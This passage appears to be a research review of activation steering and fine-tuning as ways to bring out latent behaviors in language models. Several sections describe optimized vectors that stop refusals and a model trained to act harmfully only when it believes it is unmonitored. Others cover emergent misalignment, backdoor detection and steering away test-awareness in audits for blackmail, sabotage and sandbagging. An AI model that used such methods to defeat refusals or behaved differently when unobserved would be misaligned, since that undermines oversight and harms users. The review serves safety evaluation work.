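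Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small. When a sentence mentions Mary and John and breaks off before saying who John gives some milk to, the model predicts "Mary". The researchers used optimization to find a direction in the small network in one layer, then replaced the activation along it with the value from a sentence with the two names in the opposite order. This reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. Replacing all of the small network's activations, which contain that direction, increased the preference by 8%. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

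They argue that edits to the residual stream are less prone to this problem, because everything earlier layers contribute at that position passes through it. A direction they found there reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average. After a similar removal, the direction still reduced the preference by 127.5%. This is somewhat reassuring for activation steering, which usually edits the residual stream.

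Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They applied the removal test to the third hidden number in the tiny network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Patching that number raises the output from 1 to 5, but only to 1.8 after the removal, so the test would reject the genuine pathway too. They also pointed out that the suspicious direction in GPT-2 changed the predicted name in only about 4% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They would consider such an effect, if established, "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

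The objection to the removal test seems right, but it doesn't undermine the comparison with the whole layer. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) turns that comparison into a general measure. Patching the whole state at some point in the network involves no training, so its effect shows what the network itself transmits there. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of the state add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect, as when +3 and −2 make +1. In one small Qwen model, a trained direction moved the model's judgment of a movie review about three times as far as switching to the other review did. Most such excesses disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the effect of the whole state instead of maximizing its own.

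Tanyel and Ayvaz also found 4,630 places in six models where patching the whole state had no significant positive effect. Patching only a trained direction did have one at 4,300 of these places, though it was usually small. Directions computed as a difference of averages, like most steering vectors, matched the whole state much better, with 88% of its total effect. This suggests that optimized vectors deserve more suspicion than averaged ones. However, the study only tested patching, which limits each edit to the natural difference between two inputs. Shih and colleagues found that a steering vector can be many times longer than that difference.

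The dispute is partly about what counts as belonging to the model. The idle pathway is in the weights, so in one sense it was already part of the model. For a user who can only write prompts, the pathway matters only if some input activates it. Tanyel and Ayvaz list whether such an input exists as an open question.

### From a steered success to a prompted one

A steered success can therefore overstate what prompting could achieve. It shows that the weights and the edit together can produce the behavior, but showing that a user could produce it too requires finding a prompt that works. Mishra and colleagues tried an automatic prompt optimizer, which proposed telling the model to comply and giving it the opening of the steered reply. In the example they print, the model still refused. Anyone who holds the weights can apply the edit themselves, so it makes no difference to them that the state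 is unnatural.

The likely size of the overstatement depends on the behavior. Making a model choose one name over another, or not refuse, only requires changing the probabilities of a few tokens, which many unnatural edits could do. Such edits are much less likely to make a model solve a varied set of problems by accident, because a fixed vector cannot contain all the answers. If steering makes a model solve them, most of the computation must come from the weights, as it did when the model updated its edited bit. That would be good evidence that the model has the ability, even if nobody had yet found a prompt that elicits it.

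## Which behaviors steering brings out and which it does not

Most steering studies test one behavior or a few similar ones, so they show little about which kinds of behavior a vector can bring out. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviors and compared the results with those of a short instruction.

### Fifty behaviors in one model

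The behaviors fall into five categories: formatting habits such as double spacing, stock characters such as pirates and vegan advocates, personality traits such as neuroticism, misaligned behaviors such as deception and power-seeking, and public figures such as Marie Curie. For each behavior, Bas and Novak wrote five prompts that encourage it and five that do not, and combined each prompt with 20 questions. They computed a steering vector at layer 15 from the two sets in the usual way. GPT-4.1 then rated how strongly the replies to 1,000 test prompts per behavior showed that behavior, on a scale from 0 to 100. For comparison, they also gave the unsteered model a prompt that began "You are" and described the role.

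| Category | Steering | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviors | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering adjusts dispositions, which affect how a model speaks, but cannot supply the facts that a role requires. However, the model already knew enough to imitate public figures such as Marie Curie, since the judge gave it 89.1 on them when a prompt named the person. The vector failed to bring out that knowledge. This may be because attention heads can refer back to a name in the prompt throughout the reply to look up whichever fact comes next, whereas a fixed vector gives the same push at every word.

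The contrast between traits and facts is also less certain than the table suggests. When Bas and Novak varied the steering strength from 1 to 20, stock characters and formatting habits peaked highest, while personality traits and misaligned behaviors peaked lower and faded sooner. This nearly reverses the table's order, although public figures come last in both. Formatting doesn't fit the contrast well either. Steering produced double spacing but did worse than an instruction at producing capital letters, though neither requires facts. Bas and Novak steered only at layer 15, and a different layer might have suited some behaviors better.

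Steered replies averaged 44 for relevance, compared with about 80 for prompted replies, and 49 for coherence, compared with about 88. Steering also raised the score for hallucination, or making up facts, by more than 60 points relative to prompting, the study's most dramatic result. Bas and Novak take this as a sign that such failures are easy to reach inside the model. But the result is hard to interpret, because a vector that makes replies confused and off-topic could raise the hallucination score without acting on any specific tendency to invent things. The average gains for traits and misaligned behaviors were only two or three points, so the study gives little reason to think that steering reaches behaviors that a one-line prompt cannot.

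### When the vector pushes the wrong way

The effect of steering can also vary a lot between prompts, which averages don't show. Braun and colleagues found that steering moved about a third of answers in the wrong direction across 36 sets of questions about a chat model's personality and attitudes, but the share ranged from 3% in the best set to 50% in the worst. In the worst set, steering was as likely to move an answer in the wrong direction as in the right one, though the average effect could still be positive if the shifts in the right direction were larger.

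Braun and colleagues computed the vectors from prompts written in seven different ways, and none was clearly better than the others. Vectors for the same behavior often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. If the model stored each behavior along exactly one direction, we might expect the vectors to agree more closely.

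Two properties of the examples predicted whether steering succeeded. The first is how closely the differences between paired examples agree. If two pairs differ by (2, 0) and (2, 1), the average difference, (2, 0.5), is close to both, but if they differ by (2, 0) and (−1, 2), the average, (0.5, 1), resembles neither. The second is how well the vector separates examples with the behavior from examples without it, measured as the gap between the two groups relative to the spread within them.

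Bas and Novak found no such relationship. Across their 50 behaviors, the correlation between the gap and the steering score was −0.05. The two results may be compatible, because Bas and Novak measured the gap without dividing it by the spread. A gap of 2 separates the groups cleanly if the examples lie within 0.5 of their group's average, but not if they are scattered over a range of 10.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, concludes that adding one vector is too simple to capture behaviors that a model represents non-linearly. If so, a vector may fail to elicit a behavior even when the model represents it. Bas and Novak cite Tan et al. (2024), who found that some behaviors could not be steered at any layer or strength.

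Other behaviors change gradually as steering gets stronger. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) measures how often Llama 3.3 70B asks a clarifying question instead of carrying out a slightly unkind or inappropriate request. Without steering, it did so on 40% of 50 test prompts. Adding the steering vector at three increasing strengths raised the rate to 50%, 60% and 86%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 16%, 4% and 0%. The replies remained fluent even when the vector was about as long as the state it was added to. The rise from 0% to 86% that Jalal-Kamali reports compares the strongest subtraction with the strongest addition. The experiment shows that steering can control a common behavior, but it does not test whether steering can elicit one that never appears without it.

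### Searching without naming the behavior

All these vectors start from examples of the target behavior, which is no help to someone who does not know what a model might do. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for vectors without specifying a behavior. They added a vector v at an early layer and adjusted it by optimization until the states at a later layer changed as much as possible. In simplified form, they maximized

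Σ ‖h(v) − h(0)‖^p, with ‖v‖ = R

Here h(v) is the later state at one token with the vector added, h(0) is the same state without it, and the sum runs over the tokens of the prompt. A larger p favors big changes at a few tokens. The length of v is fixed at R so that the search can't produce bigger changes just by making the vector longer. Different random starting points can lead to different vectors, and the search can also be restricted to vectors perpendicular to the earlier ones.

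When the steering vector's length, R, is too small, nothing interesting happens, and when it is too large, the model writes gibberish. For most prompts that Mack and Turner tried, a value in between gave fluent and varied replies. Random vectors of the same length usually just reworded the original reply, if they changed it at all. Mack and Turner infer that if a vector has an unusually large effect for its length, the network must use its direction. This is reasonable but not certain, because an optimized vector may work through a pathway that ordinary inputs don't activate.

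Researchers trained 32 steering vectors for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen chat model, using only the prompt "How can I make a bomb?" Most only changed the wording of the refusal. Two made the model answer as if the question were about a fantasy game, and two made it give real instructions. Subtracting one of the last two made the model refuse harmless requests, such as how to tie shoes, so that vector seems to control refusal in general.

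A vector trained on one arithmetic problem made a much smaller Qwen base model write out its reasoning and raised its accuracy on other problems of the same type from 11% to 63%. Since a fixed vector cannot contain the answers, the model must have been able to do most of this arithmetic already. A prompt asking for worked steps might have had a similar effect. Mack and Turner also looked for backdoors, which are behaviors that a developer or attacker has trained a model to show only after a secret trigger. They detected some without using the trigger but failed to detect subtler ones.

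An unsupervised search may never find the behavior that an evaluator cares about. Dunefsky and Cohan (2025), in *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*, also used a single prompt but specified a target. They optimized a vector on that prompt to make a chosen reply more likely, or an unwanted reply less likely, then tested it on other examples.

Dunefsky and Cohan tested steering on a model that another team had trained to choose harmful actions only when a scenario implied that nobody was monitoring it. They optimized each vector on one scenario in which the model behaved well. Adding their best vector made the model choose the harmful action in 93.4% of the scenarios where it normally chose the harmless one. Subtracting it made the model choose the harmless action in 83.4% of the scenarios where it normally chose the harmful one. The team that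 trained the model had built an averaged vector using only scenarios in which the model behaved well, and both adding and subtracting that vector led to harmful choices.

They also trained 24 vectors to stop a small Gemma model from refusing harmful requests. The best worked on 96.9% of test requests, but only three worked on more than 70%. Success depended heavily on which example a vector was trained on, so a single failed attempt would have been poor evidence that the model could not be steered. On Llama 3.1 8B, a vector worked on 93.1% of requests, while starting the reply with "Here's a step-by-step" worked on only 30.0%, so the vector did more than make a compliant opening more likely.

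In another of their experiments, the Gemma model continued a reply that described Albert Einstein as a musician. It usually wrote "Just kidding!" and gave the right answer. Steering removed such phrases from every reply, but the model still switched to the correct facts. Someone who measured self-correction by searching for the phrases would have wrongly concluded that steering eliminated it.

### Does steering reveal misalignment or create it?

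Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security flaws, can make it misbehave in unrelated areas. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked whether a steering vector can have the same effect. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 6,000 examples of insecure code, ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same coding prompts, and averaged the difference between their internal states. They then added this average difference to the original model's internal states at four layers while the model read a new request and began its reply.

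The original model gave no coherent harmful replies to 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT test. The fine-tuned model gave them to 20% of the requests, and the steered model to 23%. On 300 requests from another test, the rates were 0%, 29% and 35%. The small advantage of steering over fine-tuning may be noise, because what looks like the same steered model scored 34% on StrongREJECT in another part of the paper.

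Fine-tuning left Llama 3.1 8B's rate on StrongREJECT near zero (0.6%, compared with 2.2% for the original model), but adding the vector taken from the fine-tuned model raised the original model's rate to 20%. Cao and colleagues multiplied the vector by three before adding it, which may have amplified a change too weak to show in the fine-tuned model's own replies.

"Misalignment" may not be the right word for these results. Earlier work on emergent misalignment distinguished it from a loss of refusals, since a fine-tuned model can express disturbing views in open conversation while still refusing harmful requests. Cao and colleagues measured compliance with harmful requests, so their vectors may mainly have weakened refusal. The timing is consistent with this, since they steered only during the prompt and the first three steps of the reply, roughly when a model starts to refuse or comply.

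Whether the tendency was latent depends on what we count as part of it. The original model could almost certainly already write the harmful replies, since a fixed edit derived from training on code could not contain hundreds of replies about fraud or illegal goods. But the direction came from a model that had been trained further, unlike a vector computed from the original model's own states. Its success shows that the original weights respond to this direction, but not that the original model's activations would ever move along it without intervention.

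Dunefsky and Cohan provide better evidence of a latent link. According to Cao and colleagues, Dunefsky and Cohan optimized vectors to make a model write vulnerable code and found that the same vectors also produced harmful answers to unrelated questions. They did not need a misaligned model to copy from, although the doubt about optimized vectors applies here too.

### Separating a behavior from damage

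Steering can change a model's behavior just by disrupting it, so claims that it brings out a particular behavior need several controls, including a score for coherence. In a test by Cao and colleagues that steered a wider range of layers, the rate of coherent harmful replies rose from 0.3% at strength 1 to 37% at strength 2.5, then fell to 13% at strength 3 and 0% at strength 5. The rate reached 0% because only 4 of the 313 replies at that strength were coherent, not because the model had become safe again.

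A random direction of the same length is another useful control. Cao and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and colleagues (2025) in which even random vectors weakened refusal. Cao and colleagues' main control was a vector from a model fine-tuned on secure code, which produced no harmful replies and left nearly all replies coherent. This is good evidence that the type of training data matters. However, they did not rescale the two vectors to the same length, and a shorter vector would have had a weaker effect. The difference could be large, given the jump from 0.3% to 37% between strengths 1 and 2.5.

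Jalal-Kamali compared removing the clarifying-question direction from every layer with removing a random one. Removing the real direction cut the number of clarifying questions from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half of the data, and from 23 to 5 out of 50 in the other. Removing a random direction changed the wording of more than 40 replies in each half but left the counts at 19 and 23. Also comparing the effects of adding the real direction and a random one would have strengthened the claim that the real direction specifically elicits questions.

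Researchers should also check that steering leaves unrelated abilities intact. Otherwise, a low score under steering could mean that the model lacks an ability or that steering has impaired it.

### Steering a model that suspects a test

These controls matter most when developers use steering to check their own safety tests. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reports that simple classifiers can distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts using the internal states of Llama 3.3 70B, which suggests that the model represents this difference in a way that steering could target.

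In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to add type hints, which are labels for kinds of data, to its Python code during tests but not in deployment. They then steered it with a vector computed from the model before this training. The steered model wrote code as if deployed, even when the prompt contained a cue that it was being tested. Since the vector came from the earlier model, it could not simply have encoded the trained habit.

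Developers have since applied the method to models whose deployed behavior they do not know in advance. In the Claude Opus 4.6 system card (2026), Anthropic reports subtracting four vectors that represent awareness of a test or of fiction, at roughly the greatest strength that did not produce strange outputs. For controls, it used vectors from irrelevant contrasts, such as a train arriving versus leaving.

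Of the four vectors, only the one that contrasted a simulated test with an ordinary conversation clearly increased misbehavior in automated audits. The increase was moderate and came mainly from cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator. Anthropic gives two possible explanations. The model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or suspicion may be part of how it recognizes misuse, in which case suspicion would also guard against misuse in deployment. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because a model with its suspicion suppressed is not necessarily in the same state as a deployed model.

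In scenarios that tempted Claude to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, misbehavior stayed near zero with and without steering. This is only modestly reassuring, because Claude may still have suspected a test. In the blackmail scenario, steering nearly eliminated stated suspicion, but signs of unstated suspicion remained fairly common when Anthropic used another model to translate samples of Claude's internal states into words. Accuracy on two sets of practical biology questions did not change significantly when Anthropic suppressed either awareness of testing or refusal. This gives no sign of sandbagging, though the suppression may again have been incomplete, and it suggests that the edits did not damage Claude much.

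Anthropic repeated the audits on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, using three new vectors. All three moderately increased misbehavior, again mainly cooperation with misuse. The steered model still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without steering, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions being tested more than earlier models did, but with only modest effects on behavior so far.

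*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that models that detect a test may comply more readily with harmful prompts if they see no real consequences, so suspicion does not always improve behavior. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes cases that fit this pattern. The model complied even though translations of its internal states suggested that it regarded the scenario as a fake test of whether it would refuse. Those analyses read the internal states without editing them, so they can't establish that the suspicion caused the compliance. Suppressing the suspicion and checking whether the model then refused would test this more directly.

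## Steering base models to reason

Mathematical reasoning is probably the best test of whether steering can bring out something a model does not do by itself, because researchers can compare the same model before and after it learned to reason. A base model is trained only to predict text. Developers can turn it into a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. They do this by reinforcement learning or by distillation, which means training it to reproduce a stronger model's solutions. If steering makes the base model solve problems that otherwise only the reasoning model solves, the base model probably already had the ability.

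*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) compared five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, with five similar models that lacked this training. The distilled models wrote answers about twice as long (27.6 sentences on average, versus 14.4). They also spent more of each answer expressing doubt, testing examples and backtracking, which means abandoning one approach to try another. Averaged steering vectors could increase or decrease each of these behaviors in the distilled models. Because those models already backtrack without steering, the result does not show whether a vector could make a base model backtrack.

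### A direction that the base model does not act on

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin et al., 2025) studies the base model Llama-3.1-8B and a version of it distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The researchers collected the distilled model's solutions to 300 problems and had GPT-4o mark the sentences that backtracked. They then ran both models on these solutions and recorded each model's residual stream at layer 10, between 13 and 8 tokens before each backtracking sentence. These tokens come before the word "Wait", so the recorded states cannot simply reflect that word. For each model, the researchers subtracted the overall average state from the average of the recorded states to get a backtracking vector.

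The base model's vector and the reasoning model's vector had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Two unrelated directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would have a similarity close to zero, so the base model already had a direction very similar to the reasoning model's. Adding either vector to the reasoning model made it backtrack about as much, but neither vector made the base model backtrack.

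A plausible explanation is that a model trained to predict text benefits from tracking whether a writer is running into trouble, even if it never acts on this in its own writing. Ward and colleagues suggest that the direction represents a more abstract concept, which the two models use differently. If so, reasoning training built a circuit (a chain of later computations) that turns an existing signal into a change of course. This is a problem for the view that steering can bring out whatever a model represents. The base model represented something relevant to backtracking, but amplifying it did not make the model backtrack because no later layer used the signal to change course.

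The vector's effect on the reasoning model was fairly specific. It produced more backtracking than random noise or vectors for other kinds of sentence, and it did not directly raise the logits of "wait" or "but". However, the direction was also present in much of the text that did not backtrack, and backtracking sometimes occurred without it, so the direction is probably one of several triggers.

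The failure in the base model is weaker evidence. The researchers measured backtracking by counting the words "wait" and "hmm", which would miss a base model that changed course with "Actually" or with no marker at all. They also tested only averaged vectors on one pair of models. Two vectors failed to make one base model backtrack, but others might still work.

### A base model with borrowed timing

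In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) built a hybrid in which the base model writes the solution and a reasoning model decides when to steer the base model. They revised the paper substantially for ICML 2026.

The researchers first sorted the reasoning model's sentences into categories using sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a list of directions and rebuild each internal state as a sum of a few of them. Most sparse autoencoders have many thousands of directions, but these had between 5 and 50, with at most three active at once, so each direction had to represent a common type of sentence. The researchers trained them on the averaged states of 430,122 sentences. Another language model then gave each direction a name, such as "Performing Calculations" or "Problem Decomposition", based on the sentences that activated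 it most. For one reasoning model, a person independently labeled the 15 categories and agreed at least partly with 14 of the names.

The researchers then looked for vectors that make the base model produce each type of sentence. They ran the base model on the reasoning model's solutions and noted every token where its top prediction differed from the reasoning model's token. They assigned each of these tokens to a category and optimized one vector per category to make the reasoning model's tokens more probable. Alongside the vectors, they trained a small network that sets the steering strength based on the base model's state.

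When the hybrid solves a new problem, the reasoning model processes the text as the base model generates it. The autoencoder classifies the reasoning model's state, and the hybrid adds the matching vector to the base model's residual stream. It added a vector at 5% to 29% of tokens, depending on the pair of models and the test.

One problem was to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| if ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for all x from 0 to 1. The unsteered base model got it wrong. The hybrid first arrived at 1, wrote that this seemed too low, and tried specific values until it found a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, which give the correct answer, 17. The backtracking vectors failed to produce this kind of self-correction in Llama, although the base model here, Qwen2.5-32B, was larger.

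The main measure is the gap recovered:

(hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (reasoning model accuracy − base accuracy)

Across nine pairs of models, the hybrid recovered about 76% of the gap when the reasoning model was trained by reinforcement learning, but only about 11% when it was distilled. Yet the vectors acted on a larger share of tokens in the distilled pairs (12% to 24%) than in those trained purely by reinforcement learning (5% to 12%). One explanation is that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens solutions the base model could already produce (researchers dispute how far this is true), while distillation can also teach it knowledge and methods it lacked.

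### What the reasoning model contributes

The 76% does not establish that the base models could already reason this well, because the hybrid needs a reasoning model at every step. Knowing when to check a result is a large part of being good at mathematics. If the reasoning model triggers a check just after the base model makes a mistake, it has in effect identified the mistake.

Venhoff and colleagues argue convincingly that about 15 vectors could not contain the answers to hundreds of varied problems. But the reasoning model also chooses which vectors to use for each problem, and those choices can carry information. A choice among 15 categories can carry up to log₂ 15, or about 3.9 bits. In a 500-token solution with steering at 12% of tokens, 60 such choices could carry about 234 bits, whereas a three-digit answer needs only about 10. The models are unlikely to pass answers this way, and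 nothing in the training encourages them to, but the small number of vectors does not tightly limit how much help the reasoning model gives.

An experiment in the first version of the paper gives some idea of how much the timing matters. In that version, the researchers also used a general vector, fitted to randomly chosen reasoning text, alongside the category vectors. They removed or scrambled parts of the method for Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model trained on demonstrations and with reinforcement learning, and tested the effect on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

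| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 63.4% |
| General vector only | 76.8% |
| General vector, random vectors for the categories | 77.2% |
| General vector, category chosen at random | 77.8% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% |
| Reasoning model | 86.4% |

The right vectors at the right times added about 7 points, but the general vector alone added 13, which is 58% of the gap. This fits the paper's title rather poorly, since more than half of the improvement did not depend on choosing the right kind of step at the right moment. It is better evidence that the ability was already in the base model. However, in this version of the hybrid, the reasoning model also picked the most plausible token from several produced at different steering strengths, so its knowledge could directly affect the answer. The revised version sets the strength with a small network that reads only the base model's state.

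Part of the gap may also come from the prompts. In the revised experiments, the base model and the hybrid received only the question, while the reasoning model was also told to reason step by step. Giving the base model and the hybrid the same bare question makes their comparison fair and ensures that any reasoning comes from the steering. But a better prompt might have closed some of the same gap.

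The percentages can also make a gain look large when the gap is small. In one pair from the first version, the hybrid recovered 82% of the gap on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but the gap was only 2.2 points.

### Vectors trained on right answers

A simpler experiment uses no reasoning model. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) added a vector to the output of each layer of a model and used reinforcement learning to train only these vectors. An attempt earned a reward if it contained the correct boxed answer. The vectors were the same for every problem and every token, so they could not signal when the model should check its work.

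Trained steering vectors raised the GSM8K accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, the base model in which the backtracking vectors had failed, from 1% to 70%. Training all of the model's weights in the same way brought it to 76%. A small Qwen base model scored 1% without training, 74% with trained vectors and 79% with full training.

The starting scores of 1% are misleading because a base model that solves a problem but does not box its answer gets no credit. With a different prompt, the first version of the hybrid study measured 37.8% for the same Llama model on the same test. From that starting point, the vectors recovered about 84% of the gain from full training, rather than 92%. The comparison is rough because the two studies sampled and scored answers differently, but the high recovery does not seem to depend mainly on getting the model to box its answers.

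Sinii and colleagues conclude that the base models already had the reasoning skills. But their conclusion rests on what they call a working assumption, that a steering vector can only amplify features the network already contains. That is the claim in dispute, so the experiment cannot support it without some independent reason to think that the vectors hold too little information to teach the skill. Llama's vectors contain 32 × 4,096, or about 131,000, trained numbers. This is a tiny number compared with the model's 8 billion weights, but it isn't obviously too small to hold something useful about word problems.

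Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) provide such a reason in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They trained a very small weight update rather than a steering vector, and a Qwen2.5 model reached 91% on GSM8K with only 13 trained numbers, or 26 bytes. No method for solving word problems fits in 26 bytes, so nearly all of the skill must have come from the original weights. This worked only with reinforcement learning; training on demonstrations needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same accuracy. This is probably because a model learning from demonstrations has to match every word, including the teacher's style, while reinforcement learning rewards only the right answer. The hybrid's poor results with distilled models may partly reflect the same difference, in which case not all of the unrecovered 89% is missing ability.

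In a follow-up study of what the trained vectors do, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six sets of mathematics problems. The untrained model averaged 14.3% when they sampled its answers at random. The average rose to 42.9% with trained vectors at every layer and 43.8% with full training. The untrained model reached 24.8% when it always chose the most probable token, so over a third of the improvement required no new behavior.

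The researchers also trained a vector at one layer at a time. A vector in the middle of the network brought accuracy to about 40%. A vector at the last layer can only change which token the model picks, because no later layer processes it, but it still raised accuracy to 29.4%. It mainly made "To" more likely as the first word of the reply, as in "To find the total, we add". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt without the vector raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the last-layer vector's gain.

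So a two-letter word, used as a prompt, can elicit a good part of what looks like hidden reasoning ability. This makes it more credible that the ability belongs to the model, but it also means these experiments rarely show steering eliciting something that prompts cannot. The vectors in the middle layers achieved more than the one-word prompt, and it is unclear whether a longer prompt would have matched them.

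### Why averaged and optimized vectors disagree

The backtracking experiment used averaged vectors and the more successful experiments used optimization, so the method may explain much of the difference in results. Two studies compared such methods on the same models.

In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) worked with chat models instructed to answer directly. They computed the average difference between a model's states under a step-by-step prompt and a direct one. As an alternative, they searched a large sparse autoencoder for single directions that activated differently under the two prompts, and kept one that made the model more accurate on training problems. They added this direction only when the model produced its first token.

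Wang, Ma and Xu (2025), in *Eliciting Chain-of-Thought in Base LLMs via Gradient-Based Representation Optimization*, tested a method that adjusts a base model's state separately at each token until a classifier labels it as similar to states from worked solutions. The method penalizes moving the state too far from its original value.

| Model | No steering | Averaged vector | Selected or optimized edit |
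|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (chat) | 34.5% | 34.6% | 60.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B (chat) | 8.4% | 16.2% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (chat) | 24.5% | 68.4% | 73.3% |
| Gemma-7B (base) | 21.6% | 23.6% | 28.8% |
| Mistral-7B (base) | 11.3% | 13.4% | 18.2% |

All scores are for GSM8K. In Qwen3-4B, steering with a single selected direction raised accuracy by 25 points, but testing only the averaged vector at the same layer would have suggested that steering could not make the model reason. A step-by-step prompt brought accuracy to 61.1%, so the model certainly had the ability. Averaging does not always fail, since the averaged vector did nearly as well as the selected direction in Llama.

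The average difference between texts with and without reasoning can be a poor steering vector. Suppose, for illustration, that a state has two numbers and that later layers produce reasoning only when the second rises by 2. Texts with reasoning differ from texts without it by (3, 0.5) on average, because they also differ in length and layout, which affect the first number. Raising the second number by 2 would require adding four times this vector, which would also raise the first by 12 and might reduce the output to nonsense. Optimization is based on how each direction affects the output, so it would find a vector close to (0, 1), and adding twice that vector would be enough.

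The optimization target also matters. Wang and colleagues optimized the state to resemble a worked solution, and the base models improved by only about 7 points. Sinii's team trained vectors on correct answers, which improved base models far more, even though the vectors were the same at every token. Writing at length does not ensure accuracy. When He and colleagues suppressed 25 reasoning-related directions in Qwen3-4B, its answers to a step-by-step prompt stayed about as long, but its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1% to 12.1%.

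No form of steering helped consistently on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Step-by-step prompts did not help there either, so the problem was probably not that the models failed to reason unprompted.

### Three verdicts on one base model

Three of these studies steered Llama-3.1-8B, with different results. The averaged backtracking vectors had no visible effect. In the first version of the hybrid study, optimized vectors with borrowed timing raised the model's accuracy from 37.8% to 63.4% on GSM8K, but only from 27.8% to 29.6% on the harder MATH500 problems. With vectors trained on right answers, the model reached 70% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH500.

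These results can be reconciled because backtracking is only one part of reasoning, and a model can solve grade-school problems without it. The base model evidently had most of the abilities it needed for those problems, but the averaged vectors were a poor way to elicit them.

MATH500 seems to be a different case. Reinforcement learning on all of Llama's weights reached only 27%, so the trained vectors came fairly close to what that kind of training could achieve. No vector came near the 79.8% scored by the distilled version of the same model, even with a reasoning model to guide it. The demonstrations may have taught the model something new, or built circuits, like the missing one for backtracking, that a fixed vector cannot replace. Sinii and colleagues also tried only a narrow range of training settings, so a longer run of reinforcement learning might have scored higher.

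If one averaged vector fails to elicit a behavior, that is very weak evidence that the base model cannot produce it. The evidence would be stronger if vectors optimized for success at the task also failed, at several layers and from several starting points. Even then, the model might have the necessary parts but lack the connections between them, and only changing the weights would show what it could do with those parts.

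## Fine-tuning: releasing an ability or teaching it

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can build connections that a fixed steering vector cannot replace. It can therefore produce behaviors that steering cannot, but it can also teach a model the ability it was meant to reveal. If a model fails a test and then passes it after fine-tuning, the improvement alone is not enough to tell whether fine-tuning released the ability or taught it.

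*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that the difference matters in practice, because people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent ability, while teaching a missing one takes more information. Developers who fine-tune their own models to estimate worst-case misuse also face the question of whether the fine-tuning released an ability or taught it.

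Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, because the rewards contain no worked solutions, whereas demonstrations can supply a whole method.

### Counting successes over many attempts

The usual measure in this debate is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

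pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1% chance of succeeding per attempt will almost always fail a single try. The chance that it fails 256 times in a row is 0.99^256, or about 8%, so its pass@256 is about 92%. With a one in 10,000 chance per attempt, its pass@256 is only 2.5%.

Researchers average pass@k over a set of problems. One model might solve every problem half the time, while another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with ten attempts the first reaches 99.9% and the second stays at 50%. To estimate pass@k, researchers draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and compute the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain a success:

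1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one success in 64 attempts, half of the possible groups of 32 attempts contain it, so the pass@32 estimate is 50%.

Increasing k is one way to test this. The untrained model should catch up if training only made rare successes common, but a gap should remain if training taught the model to solve new problems.

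### What a penalized reward can reach

A standard form of reinforcement learning rewards good replies but penalizes the model for moving away from the original, or reference, model. For a given prompt, let p0(y) be the reference model's probability of reply y, q(y) the trained model's probability, and R(y) the reward. Training then tries to maximize

Σ q(y)·R(y) − β·Σ q(y)·log[q(y)/p0(y)]

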